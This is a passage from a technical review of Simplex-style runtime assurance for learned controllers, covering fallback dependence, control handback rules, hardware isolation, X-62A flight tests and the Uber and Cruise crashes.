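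Substitution doesn't always do this much damage. Hamilton and colleagues found that pendulum controllers learned well from the fallback's commands when trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses older experience and favours unfamiliar commands. The SAC results can't show whether this also holds for docking, because the controllers docked in at most 6% of runs in two dimensions, with or without a safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values had been chosen for PPO.

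### When a penalty for interventions works

Penalising the network whenever the fallback intervened remedied the problem in three of the four Simplex groups trained with PPO. Those controllers docked in 88% to 94% of runs, with or without the fallback, and broke a limit on only about one step per run when running alone. The penalty did not work in the two-dimensional case in the table, where the controllers still broke a limit on 148 steps per run.

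Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work, but their tables suggest an explanation. Each intervention deducts 0.001 points, while each step above the speed limit deducts at least 0.1. In the two-dimensional case with an implicit set, the fallback seems to have kept the craft below the limit. Unpenalised controllers scored about +2 per run there, even in an evaluation that counted every penalty. Their 137 interventions per run took off 0.14 points, much less than docking added.

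In three dimensions with the same type of fallback, the unpenalised controllers scored −33, a score possible only if they often sped despite the fallback. The larger penalty still applied, and controllers trained with it learned to slow down. If this reading is right, the network learned less when paired with the fallback that worked better.

The docking rate alone may not show that a controller depends on its filter. In two dimensions, penalised controllers trained with a filter docked in 77% to 80% of runs after it was removed, but broke a limit on about 150 steps per run. Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a safeguard and penalising violations where possible. Where training has to be safe, they recommend penalising the controller when the safeguard intervenes.

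A safeguard can also make a good controller fail. In three dimensions, controllers trained without a safeguard but with a speeding penalty docked in 80% of runs when tested alone. With the implicit filter on, the same controllers docked in 3% of runs, and the filter intervened at every step. Three groups trained with this filter in different ways had the same average score to four decimal places, so the filter must have been controlling the craft regardless of the network's commands. Hamilton and colleagues don't explain the cause. If the filter was faulty, the failure was not emergent, but either way, tests of the learned controller alone would have missed it.

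### When dependence is a design choice

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that is meant to keep its fallback permanently. The network chooses both a command and how long to hold it before the next measurement, because fewer measurements save computing and communication. If a prediction shows the machine leaving its safe range, the fallback replaces the command and returns to the shortest interval. The network is meant to perform as well as possible within the limits the fallback enforces.

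This arrangement allowed much longer intervals than a conventional rule for choosing them:

| Machine | Learned controller | Conventional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.397 s | 0.202 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.212 s |
| Drone moving in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.080 s |

Removing the fallback shortened the learned controller's average interval by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. But the best controller for the pole on a cart triggered an override in only 0.04% of cases, and the SAC controllers triggered none. Each override carried a 100-point penalty in training. Haroon and colleagues found that PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the fallback, whereas Hamilton and colleagues had found that PPO gained more than SAC from training with a fallback. Which algorithm works better evidently depends on the task and the reward.

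The fallback checks only when the network schedules a measurement. The network therefore controls part of its own supervision, which is acceptable only if the prediction is accurate for the whole interval between measurements.

The safety argument's assumptions determine whether a controller's dependence on its fallback is a fault. Suppose the fallback is unavailable on one mission in 1,000. A controller that would crash on every mission without it then crashes about once in 1,000 missions. A controller that needs rescuing only once in 1,000 missions crashes for this reason about once in a million, if its need for rescue is independent of the fallback's availability. An engineer who counts the dependent controller and its fallback as two layers of protection has only one. Dependence is defensible if the engineer claims only one layer, proves that it works and stops the machine when it is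 unavailable. It becomes a fault when somebody switches off the fallback for a test or moves the controller to a machine with a weaker fallback.

### Rules for handing control back

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the fallback controller keeps control once it takes over, which usually ends the mission. Phan and colleagues designed their Neural Simplex architecture to return control to the network automatically so that the mission can continue. It first either simulates the network for ten steps to check that no new takeover would follow, or requires a fixed margin from the switching boundary.

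They tested the margin rule on a simulated rover that drives between 12 round obstacles to a target. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over about 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The fallback brakes, turns the rover in a random safe direction and drives on until all 32 distance sensors measure at least 0.81 metres of free space. The gap between 0.41 and 0.81 metres is the hysteresis band.

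The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds, per affected run. An average run with the network alone lasted 139 steps. The return rule therefore adds substantially to the time under fallback control in an obstacle field, where 0.81 metres of free space on all sides may be hard to find. Phan and colleagues do not report how often control changed hands within a run, so the 16 seconds might be one long takeover or many short ones. They also do not report how many of the 456 runs reached the target, because they measured performance only for the network alone.

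Neural Simplex also uses the time under the fallback to retrain the network. The network keeps proposing commands, and a simulator predicts what each would have done. An unrecoverable proposal incurs a penalty of 20,000 points, twice the reward for reaching the target. The predictions show what would have happened without the fallback, which is the information missing from the docking data. After retraining, runs that needed a takeover fell from 100 to 8 in 1,000, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training reduced takeovers only to 78.

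The improvement was not steady. After 20,000 updates, 49 runs timed out, up from 35 before retraining. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the network may have partly learned the map. Retraining during operation also invalidates any coverage figure measured beforehand.

The ten-step simulation rule had similar drawbacks with the pendulum on a cart. The fallback took over in 28 of 2,000 runs and stayed in control for an average of 160 steps each time, about a third of the maximum run length. Only one of these takeovers occurred in the second half of the experiment. In a simulated artificial pancreas, whose fallback turns off the insulin, takeovers occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained both networks, so retraining had a lot to correct.

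### Checking a new plan at every step

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that, at every step, simulates the learned controller's command followed by a plan from the fallback controller. If the sequence is unsafe, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The learned controller regains control as soon as one plan is acceptable, with no waiting period or extra margin.

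In one test, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The monitor rejected ten plans, and all the robots still reached their targets. The closest two came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum of 1.7. Ten rejections would mean one three-second takeover by the fallback if they were consecutive, or ten takeovers of 0.3 seconds each if they were scattered. The total time under the fallback is the same, but only the scattered takeovers could be chattering.

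In tests with simulated F-16s, this rule gave the learned controller a lot of freedom but left little margin. An existing collision-avoidance system based on neural networks kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Mehmood and colleagues made the same networks the fallback in their architecture and set the minimum separation at 1,500 feet. The aircraft then flew much straighter and came within 1,600 feet of each other. With three aircraft, the original system let two pass 175 feet apart, while the new one kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance under the new system was 1,500.5 feet.

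A limit of half a foot is enough if the simulation matches reality exactly. Real aircraft would need a larger limit or a monitor that allows for uncertainty. Mehmood and colleagues tried such a monitor with seven robots, and calculating all the positions the robots might reach took about two milliseconds.

The 15 aircraft also began to circle the centre as if on a roundabout, a manoeuvre nobody had programmed. It was harmless and even useful, but it arose from the interaction between the controllers and the checks, as an emergent failure would.

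For a one-tenth-scale racing car, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, chose a waiting period. The learned controller regains command only after behaving safely for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds. The table compares the rules:

| Design | When control returns | Reported use of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
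| Traditional Simplex | Never, or when a person allows it | – |
| Neural Simplex, rover | 0.81 metres free on all sides | 456 of 10,000 runs, 156 steps each |
| Neural Simplex, pendulum | Ten simulated steps without a takeover | 28 of 2,000 runs, 160 steps each |
| Racing car | 25 safe control periods | – |
| Black-Box Simplex, robots | One new plan passes | 10 rejected plans in one run |

These figures can't be used to rank the rules because they come from different machines and learned controllers. Phan and colleagues say that the rover and pendulum were not very sensitive to the exact margin or number of simulated steps, but give no measurements for other values. A direct test would run the same machine and learned controller under every rule. It would also have to include delays and sensor noise because, according to the mathematics, a switch without a waiting period is most likely to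 chatter when measurements fluctuate.

### Learning when to switch

The switching rule can also be learned. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a switch for a simulated six-rotor drone. The fallback stops the rotors and opens a parachute, so the switch cannot be reversed. Without the fallback, random winds blew the drone out of its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights. The training signal subtracts one point for leaving the airspace and an adjustable amount for opening the parachute.

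Lazarus and colleagues switch controllers using a rule that compares two weighted sums of nine quantities, including the distance to the boundary, the speed and the wind. The rule can therefore distinguish a drone flying towards the boundary from one flying along it, which a simple distance threshold cannot do. They did not use a neural network for the switch because it would be as hard to verify as the controller it supervises.

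Training nearly failed because opening the parachute is irreversible. A learning algorithm has to try both options, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. If it opens the parachute at random on 0.1% of steps, 63% of 1,000-step flights end that way. With random initial weights, the parachute opened in every flight, so the algorithm had no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first training on flights in which a distance threshold controlled the parachute.

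The finished switch led to fewer parachute openings than the distance threshold for the same level of safety. However, the comparison covers only one autopilot on a single route with four waypoints. The switch learned from this autopilot's flights, so it may become less accurate if the autopilot changes. The reverse happened in the docking experiments, where the learned controller had adapted to its safeguard.

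### Letting the two channels share what they see

Even a perfect switching rule can't prevent unnecessary takeovers if the safety channel has too little information about its surroundings. Perception Simplex is an architecture for self-driving cars that gives the safety channel its own obstacle detector, based on a laser scanner and ordinary geometry. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this guarantee determines how fast the car may safely drive. If the learned channel misses an obstacle, the safety channel stops the car. But the safety channel has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also stop for a parked car that is not in the way.

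*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds two-way information sharing between the learned channel and the safety channel. The learned channel sends lane positions to the safety channel, which then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. The safety channel sends the learned channel any obstacles it has missed and lets it propose a new path. If the new path fails the safety check, the car brakes.

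To test the lane information, Bansal and colleagues recorded the learned channel's commands on an empty road in CARLA. They then replayed these commands with an obstacle present, as if the learned channel had missed it. There were ten runs for each design and obstacle position:

| Design | Obstacle in lane: crashes | Obstacle in next lane: completed runs | Average time for completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
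| Learned channel alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The nine incomplete runs with Perception Simplex are emergent failures. The learned channel would have passed the obstacle safely, and the safety channel braked as specified, but the car did not reach its destination. Sharing lane information reduced these failures to three. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, neither Simplex design completed a run, because the experiment ended when the car stopped.

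The learned driver in CARLA could not accept messages about missed obstacles, so Bansal and colleagues tested these messages with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The researchers contrast this with CARLA, where the car completed none, but both the simulator and the planner had changed, so the messages may explain only part of the improvement. The messages helped only when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

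### Which exchanges open new paths for error

Safety standards normally forbid a safety channel from using the output of an unverified network. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is possible. Their proof uses a diagram in which an arrow from one function to another means that errors can spread from the first to the second. The safety channel may use a learned function's output if no chain of arrows connects that function to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. They classify lane detection as such a function. The safety channel may not use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one error could then disable both that detector and the safety channel's own. They leave out functions that receive the learned obstacle detector's output, since these would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

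The guarantee is that the car remains safe if obstacle detection is the only learned function that fails. The proof confirms that sharing lane information preserves this guarantee. When lane detection fails as well, sharing can make matters worse. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe plan, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety channel. If both learned functions fail, the probability of an unsafe plan is:

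| Design | Formula | With $f_1 = 0.1$, $f_2 = f_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 32.5% |
| Learned channel alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 55% |

If the learned channel misses a parked car and also places it in the wrong lane, Perception Simplex would still brake for the car, but Synergistic Simplex might ignore it. If every lane error misleads the safety channel, so that $f_3 = 1$, the safety channel gives no protection in this situation. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk of sharing marginal and say that it introduces no new failure modes, because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. Sharing does leave the guarantee unchanged, but it makes possible an accident that Perception Simplex would have braked to avoid.

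How much this matters depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together, which the proof doesn't address. It counts them as independent because neither uses the other's output, but fog or a fault in their shared camera could still affect both. In the CARLA test, a single neural network produced both outputs. An error in its early layers could hide an obstacle from the learned channel and also produce a false lane position that hides the obstacle from the safety channel. Bansal and colleagues don't let the safety channel use those early layers directly, but the same error can reach it through the lane information. Their experiments could not reveal this problem because they assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

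The link in the other direction is safer in principle, because every new path has to pass the same check as the old one. But it can delay braking, because the safety channel first waits for a new proposal. The proof assumes that a safe command still exists after this wait, so the designer has to include the wait in the takeover delay.

Nobody has yet tested the two links together. In a car with both links, a lane error could make the safety channel ignore an obstacle, and the learned channel would then receive no warning about it.

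## Tests on hardware and in flight

In Mehmood and colleagues' simulations, a half-foot margin was enough to keep the jets apart only because they moved exactly as the monitor predicted. Real machines have delayed responses, imprecise measurements and limited computing power.

When a drone has to sidestep another drone flying towards it, less frequent checks by the monitor mean that it must start to turn aside from farther away. Slagel and colleagues derived the extra distance as twice the maximum speed multiplied by the time between checks. At a maximum speed of 15 m/s, checking every 0.1 seconds instead of continuously adds 3 metres.

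Actuators add a delay that depends on their position at handover. Suppose the learned controller has turned an aircraft's nose wheel 20 degrees to the right, the fallback commands 20 degrees to the left, and the wheel turns at 40 degrees per second. The wheel takes one second to reach the commanded angle, and the aircraft keeps turning right for the first half of that second. A test of the fallback alone would probably start with the wheel straight and miss that first half second.

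The two controllers may also compete for processor time and memory, so a fallback that always meets its deadline when it runs alone can miss it while the network is running.

### How a crash can stop the fallback too

In the simplest version of the Simplex architecture, the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback are three programs under one operating system. If a bug in the learned controller crashes the operating system, the monitor and the fallback stop too, even though neither contains an error. The machine may keep carrying out the last command it received. A proof that the fallback's commands are safe doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if the fallback is running.

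In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out that even formally verified safeguards can fail along with the controller if they share its operating system, supporting software or processor. Their System-Level Simplex moves the safeguards into separate hardware. The design withstood faults that they deliberately caused in the controller software and operating system of an inverted pendulum. They also applied it to a pacemaker. In an industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture...*, Bak (2009) verified the switching logic with model checking, which examines every state that a model of the system can reach, and generated the circuit design from the result.

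Separate hardware removes the shared processor as a common cause, but both controllers may still depend on the same sensors, actuators and power supply.

### Two operating systems on one chip

Separate computers need space and power that a small robot may not have. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts both controllers on one chip and separates them with a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating systems that gives each one its own processor cores, memory and devices. The network runs under Linux on one side, and the monitor and fallback run on the other, which alone controls the motors. The network receives measurements and can only send back a proposed command, so the fallback keeps running if Linux crashes. The hypervisor also reserves memory bandwidth to limit how much the network can slow the fallback down.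 A fault in the hypervisor or the chip could still stop both controllers.

Their first machine was a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm, with a new motor command every 4 milliseconds and a monitor that ran every 2. They measured each step 10,000 times:

| Step | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Calculate how close the pendulum is to its limit | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
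| Choose the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Complete the control cycle, including the network's answer | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The monitor's work takes almost no time, but the slowest complete cycle took almost 14 times as long as the fastest and ended only 24 microseconds before the deadline. The network has only 769 parameters. Since 10,000 cycles last only 40 seconds, a longer run might well include a late answer. The monitor checks for late answers and can switch to the fallback. A late answer then reduces performance instead of safety, but the fallback may interrupt a network whose command was correct.

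The monitor reduces the pendulum's state to one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. The number grows with the square of the deviation, so the pendulum must return to about a third of the permitted deviation before the network regains control. In the published test, someone pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The fallback then steadied it and the network resumed control. Nesti and colleagues do not report how many pushes they tried.

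The researchers left out the one-step prediction that the switching rule needs for its guarantee, partly because computing time was short. The monitor therefore reacts only after the pendulum has left the estimated set. They consider this acceptable because the estimated set is much smaller than the real one, and they never saw the late reaction cause a failure. To check the estimate, they sampled states on the edge of the set in simulation and varied the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered the pendulum from every sampled state. This is good evidence for that pendulum, but a designer who left out the prediction on a faster machine would have to check how far that machine can move in one cycle.

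### A rover, a cardboard box and a simulated attack

The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. A network set the rover's speed and turning rate using three distances measured by a laser scanner. The fallback limited the speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s closer in. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person released it. Nesti and colleagues had to find suitable limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

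The rover stopped in time when driven at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. When a cardboard box was thrown in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one scanner cycle of 100 milliseconds. At 3 m/s, the rover covers 30 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake.

Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack by doubling the network's commands. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop, but it weaved and came close enough to the walls to trigger the speed limits. They suggest that it weaved because the network had never driven that fast. The limiter may also have contributed. If it reduces only the forward speed, as the published limits suggest, a command of 2 m/s and 2 radians per second becomes 1 m/s and 2 radians per second, which reduces the rover's turning radius from one metre to half a metre. Repeating the run without the limiter would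 show whether it contributed to the weaving.

The attack also invalidated an assumption behind the fallback. Nesti and colleagues had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide. They considered small zones safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The attack raised that limit to 2 m/s, though the rover happened not to hit a wall.

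The team concedes that this was hardly a real cyberattack. The attacker changed a setting that the team had provided and did not try to break through the hypervisor, so the test provides little evidence about the hypervisor's isolation. Three members of the team have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The team recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but again does not give the number of runs.

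### Steering along a runway by camera

When an aircraft taxis by camera, the monitor has to detect when the network's estimates from the image are no longer reliable. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) studied such a system in a flight simulator. A network trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller steered. With a limit of 40 feet from the centreline, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway.

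*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) lists 28 requirements for the monitor to check. The monitor can intervene because of the time of day, fog, a network output that freezes or jumps, or an aircraft that keeps heading outwards near the edge of the runway. Dirt on the lens counts only in the parts of the image where simulations showed that it disturbs the network, such as near the horizon, because reacting to every spot would cause many false alarms. Neither study reports a rate of false alarms or missed failures. At least one threshold looks too generous, since the monitor permits operation until 2:30 p.m. although He and Schumann found that performance drops after 2 p.m.

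The monitor also avoids false alarms by responding only to problems that persist. In the 2022 study, one rule raises an alarm when the heading has been more than 10 degrees off for over 10 seconds. At the maximum permitted speed of 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off drifts 8.7 metres sideways in that time. If it started on the centreline, it uses more than two thirds of its 40 feet before the fallback acts.

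When the first network is unsuitable, the switch tries a second one, which performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. The verified fallback takes over only if neither is suitable. He, Schumann and Yu suggest that the fallback could estimate the position from the aircraft's past movement or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. The second network is no better verified than the first, so switching to it is only as reliable as the simulations that showed where each network works. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so repeating 1,000 of them after retraining would take 50 hours.

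To prevent chattering, He and Schumann's 2023 version lets the second network take command only after it has been inactive for 20 seconds. The 2024 design can also fade from one component to the next to avoid a jolt. During the fade, however, the aircraft follows a blend of two controllers, and the blend can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone. He and Schumann leave the problem of harmful switching transients to future work.

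Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, takes a different approach to the same task. The work was part of a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, used Boeing's taxiing platform. Instead of judging the image, three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline themselves:

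| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by edge and pattern detection | GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | The other two are unavailable |

The fallback predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and can let it continue normally, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct itself, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, and its result helps determine when to lift a restriction.

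Cofer tested this with two networks that were deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and tested taxiing at 4 p.m., and the other was trained only on afternoon images and tested taxiing at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both demonstrations, but Cofer gives no error rates.

The three monitors are not independent. The vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, so an error in one can pass to the other, and glare could cause errors in both the vision monitor and the network. The inertial monitor is useful only briefly, because a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts its position estimate off by 18 metres after a minute.

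Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated a learned taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center.

### The X-62A flights

The most demanding flights with learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that was also a candidate for the wingman test. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers first uploaded their software to the aircraft in December 2022 and flew it several times within days. In under a year they were flying dogfights against a piloted F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 flights in total, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet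 of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

Several safeguards protected these flights, including the aircraft's "safety trip" system and a safety pilot, who is always on board. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits the safety trip system with letting developers update a learned controller and fly it again within hours. FlightGlobal reports that, according to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to intervene in the dogfights. Nobody touched the controls during a later flight with the Secretary of the Air Force on board.

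In February 2026, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* reported on software for evading missiles, again with test pilots who could disengage it. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a campaign called HAVE HEAT, in which a learned controller used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* adds that recent tests combined outside developers' software with safety constraints, after only three months of development. In both HAVE HEAT and a parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits set by the user (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test...*).

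*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a separate, week-long series of X-62A flights that tested the safeguard itself. A safety filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. But a pilot can't change commands as rapidly as a neural network, so the flights don't show how the filter would cope with a jittery learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a filter with a neural network, but only on a simulated X-62A.

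### What flights without an accident can show

The team changed almost 5,000 lines of code per flight on average, so the 21 flights tested a series of different systems, most of which can have flown only a few times. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The safeguards let developers try new versions quickly, which helps research, but the safeguards' coverage can change with each version, as it did for Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car.

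It is also unclear why the safety pilots didn't have to intervene. The learned controller may have stayed well inside its limits, or the automatic layers may have corrected it first. The first would be evidence about the controller and the second about the safeguards, and only a count of automatic interventions would show which happened. If no layer intervened, the flight didn't test a takeover. A test point in which a pilot deliberately tries to exceed a limit therefore reveals more about a safeguard than an uneventful dogfight does.

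The conditions were also favourable. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A flights up to then involved no real-world sensors and no uncooperative opponents. HAVE HEAT has since added a real sensor. The plan for the wingman test required the team to simulate every scenario before flying it. Such restrictions are sensible, but they exclude many of the unexpected situations in which a monitor, a fallback and a learned controller are most likely to interfere with each other.

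Even a few flights can prove that a learned controller can fly a real fighter with its safeguards connected, despite delays and noise that a simulator may leave out. They can also quickly reveal a serious integration fault, since a takeover that fails half the time would almost certainly fail at least once in ten attempts. Finding rare failures takes far more flying. DARPA (2026) announced in July that it had flown an AI-controlled F-16, one of several converted from the regular fleet. The programme can collect flight hours faster with several aircraft, but the hours can be combined into a single accident rate only if the learned controller and its safeguards stay unchanged throughout.

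## Failures of deployed systems

Vehicles on public roads cover far more distance than any flight test, so they eventually meet rare situations that a short test programme misses. After a serious failure, investigators sometimes publish enough detail to show how each part was supposed to behave and what it did. The best-documented cases involve three different fallbacks: a person behind the wheel, an automatic manoeuvre after a collision, and a remote team shared by a fleet.

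### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

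| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | By turns unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, not in the path | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the path | Withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the path | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

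The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers.

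The car had three possible sources of emergency braking. The first was Volvo's factory system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between simultaneous brake commands. The second was Uber's own software. It limited braking to 7 m/s² and waited a second before braking hard, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't use it to soften the impact. The third was the operator, who had to handle everything beyond those limits.

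Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also tested a real XC90 with a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

Removing only the one-second pause, the most conspicuous fault, would have achieved little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, and even without the pause it would have reached the same spot at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been just over 20 mph. Each restriction made false alarms less harmful, but together they left the software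 almost unable to stop the car in an emergency.

The crash was emergent only if the operator is not counted as part of the system. Uber's and Volvo's systems both behaved as their designers intended, and without Uber's system, Volvo's braking would have been active and would probably have saved the pedestrian. Strictly, though, the operator was a part that broke its specification, because Uber required her to watch the road and banned phones, and she was streaming a video. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

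### Why people make poor fallbacks

The strict verdict depends on a specification that few people can meet for long. The operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel half a kilometre. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it said it seldom checked the recordings.

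The car's alert came too late for even an attentive operator to stop. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact, but the alert came only 0.2 seconds before. The software had begun to withhold braking a second earlier, partly to let the operator take over, but gave no signal that it was doing so. A signal at that point would also have been too late for a full stop.

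Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging, so she could handle a handover that gave her three seconds. To prevent the crash, she would have had to recognise the danger before the software did, acting as the monitor as well as the fallback.

Improving the learned controller can make the operator's job harder. According to research that the NTSB cites, people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it fails rarely. Suppose a car creates one hazard every 1,000 kilometres and its operator resolves 99% of them, so it has one accident per 100,000 kilometres. If engineers make hazards ten times rarer, but the operator pays less attention and resolves only 90%, the accident rate stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues saw their automatic monitor's coverage fall, apparently because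 the remaining hazards were harder, but a human operator's coverage can fall even when the hazards are no harder.

Uber had weakened this fallback further about five months before the crash by replacing its two-person crews with a single operator. A tablet had made unusual events easier to note, but the person responsible for braking now had to look away from the road to use it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. To make the two companies' systems compatible, engineers moved Uber's radars to another frequency and gave the brakes a rule for choosing between Uber's system and Volvo's. The incompatibility that had seemed to justify switching off a working safeguard took about nine months to solve. Uber tested the new arrangement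 at no more than 25 mph, so its report of no increase in false alarms is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

Ships have had the same trouble with much simpler automation. The NTSB lists the grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket in June 1995 among its examples of complacency. The ship's GPS antenna cable had come loose, and the receiver had switched to a fallback that estimated the position from heading and speed. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions. For more than a day, the officers failed to notice the small indication on the display, and the ship ended up about 17 miles off course. The fallback existed for ordinary component failures like the loose cable, but it kept the ship going so smoothly that nobody realised it had taken over.

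### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

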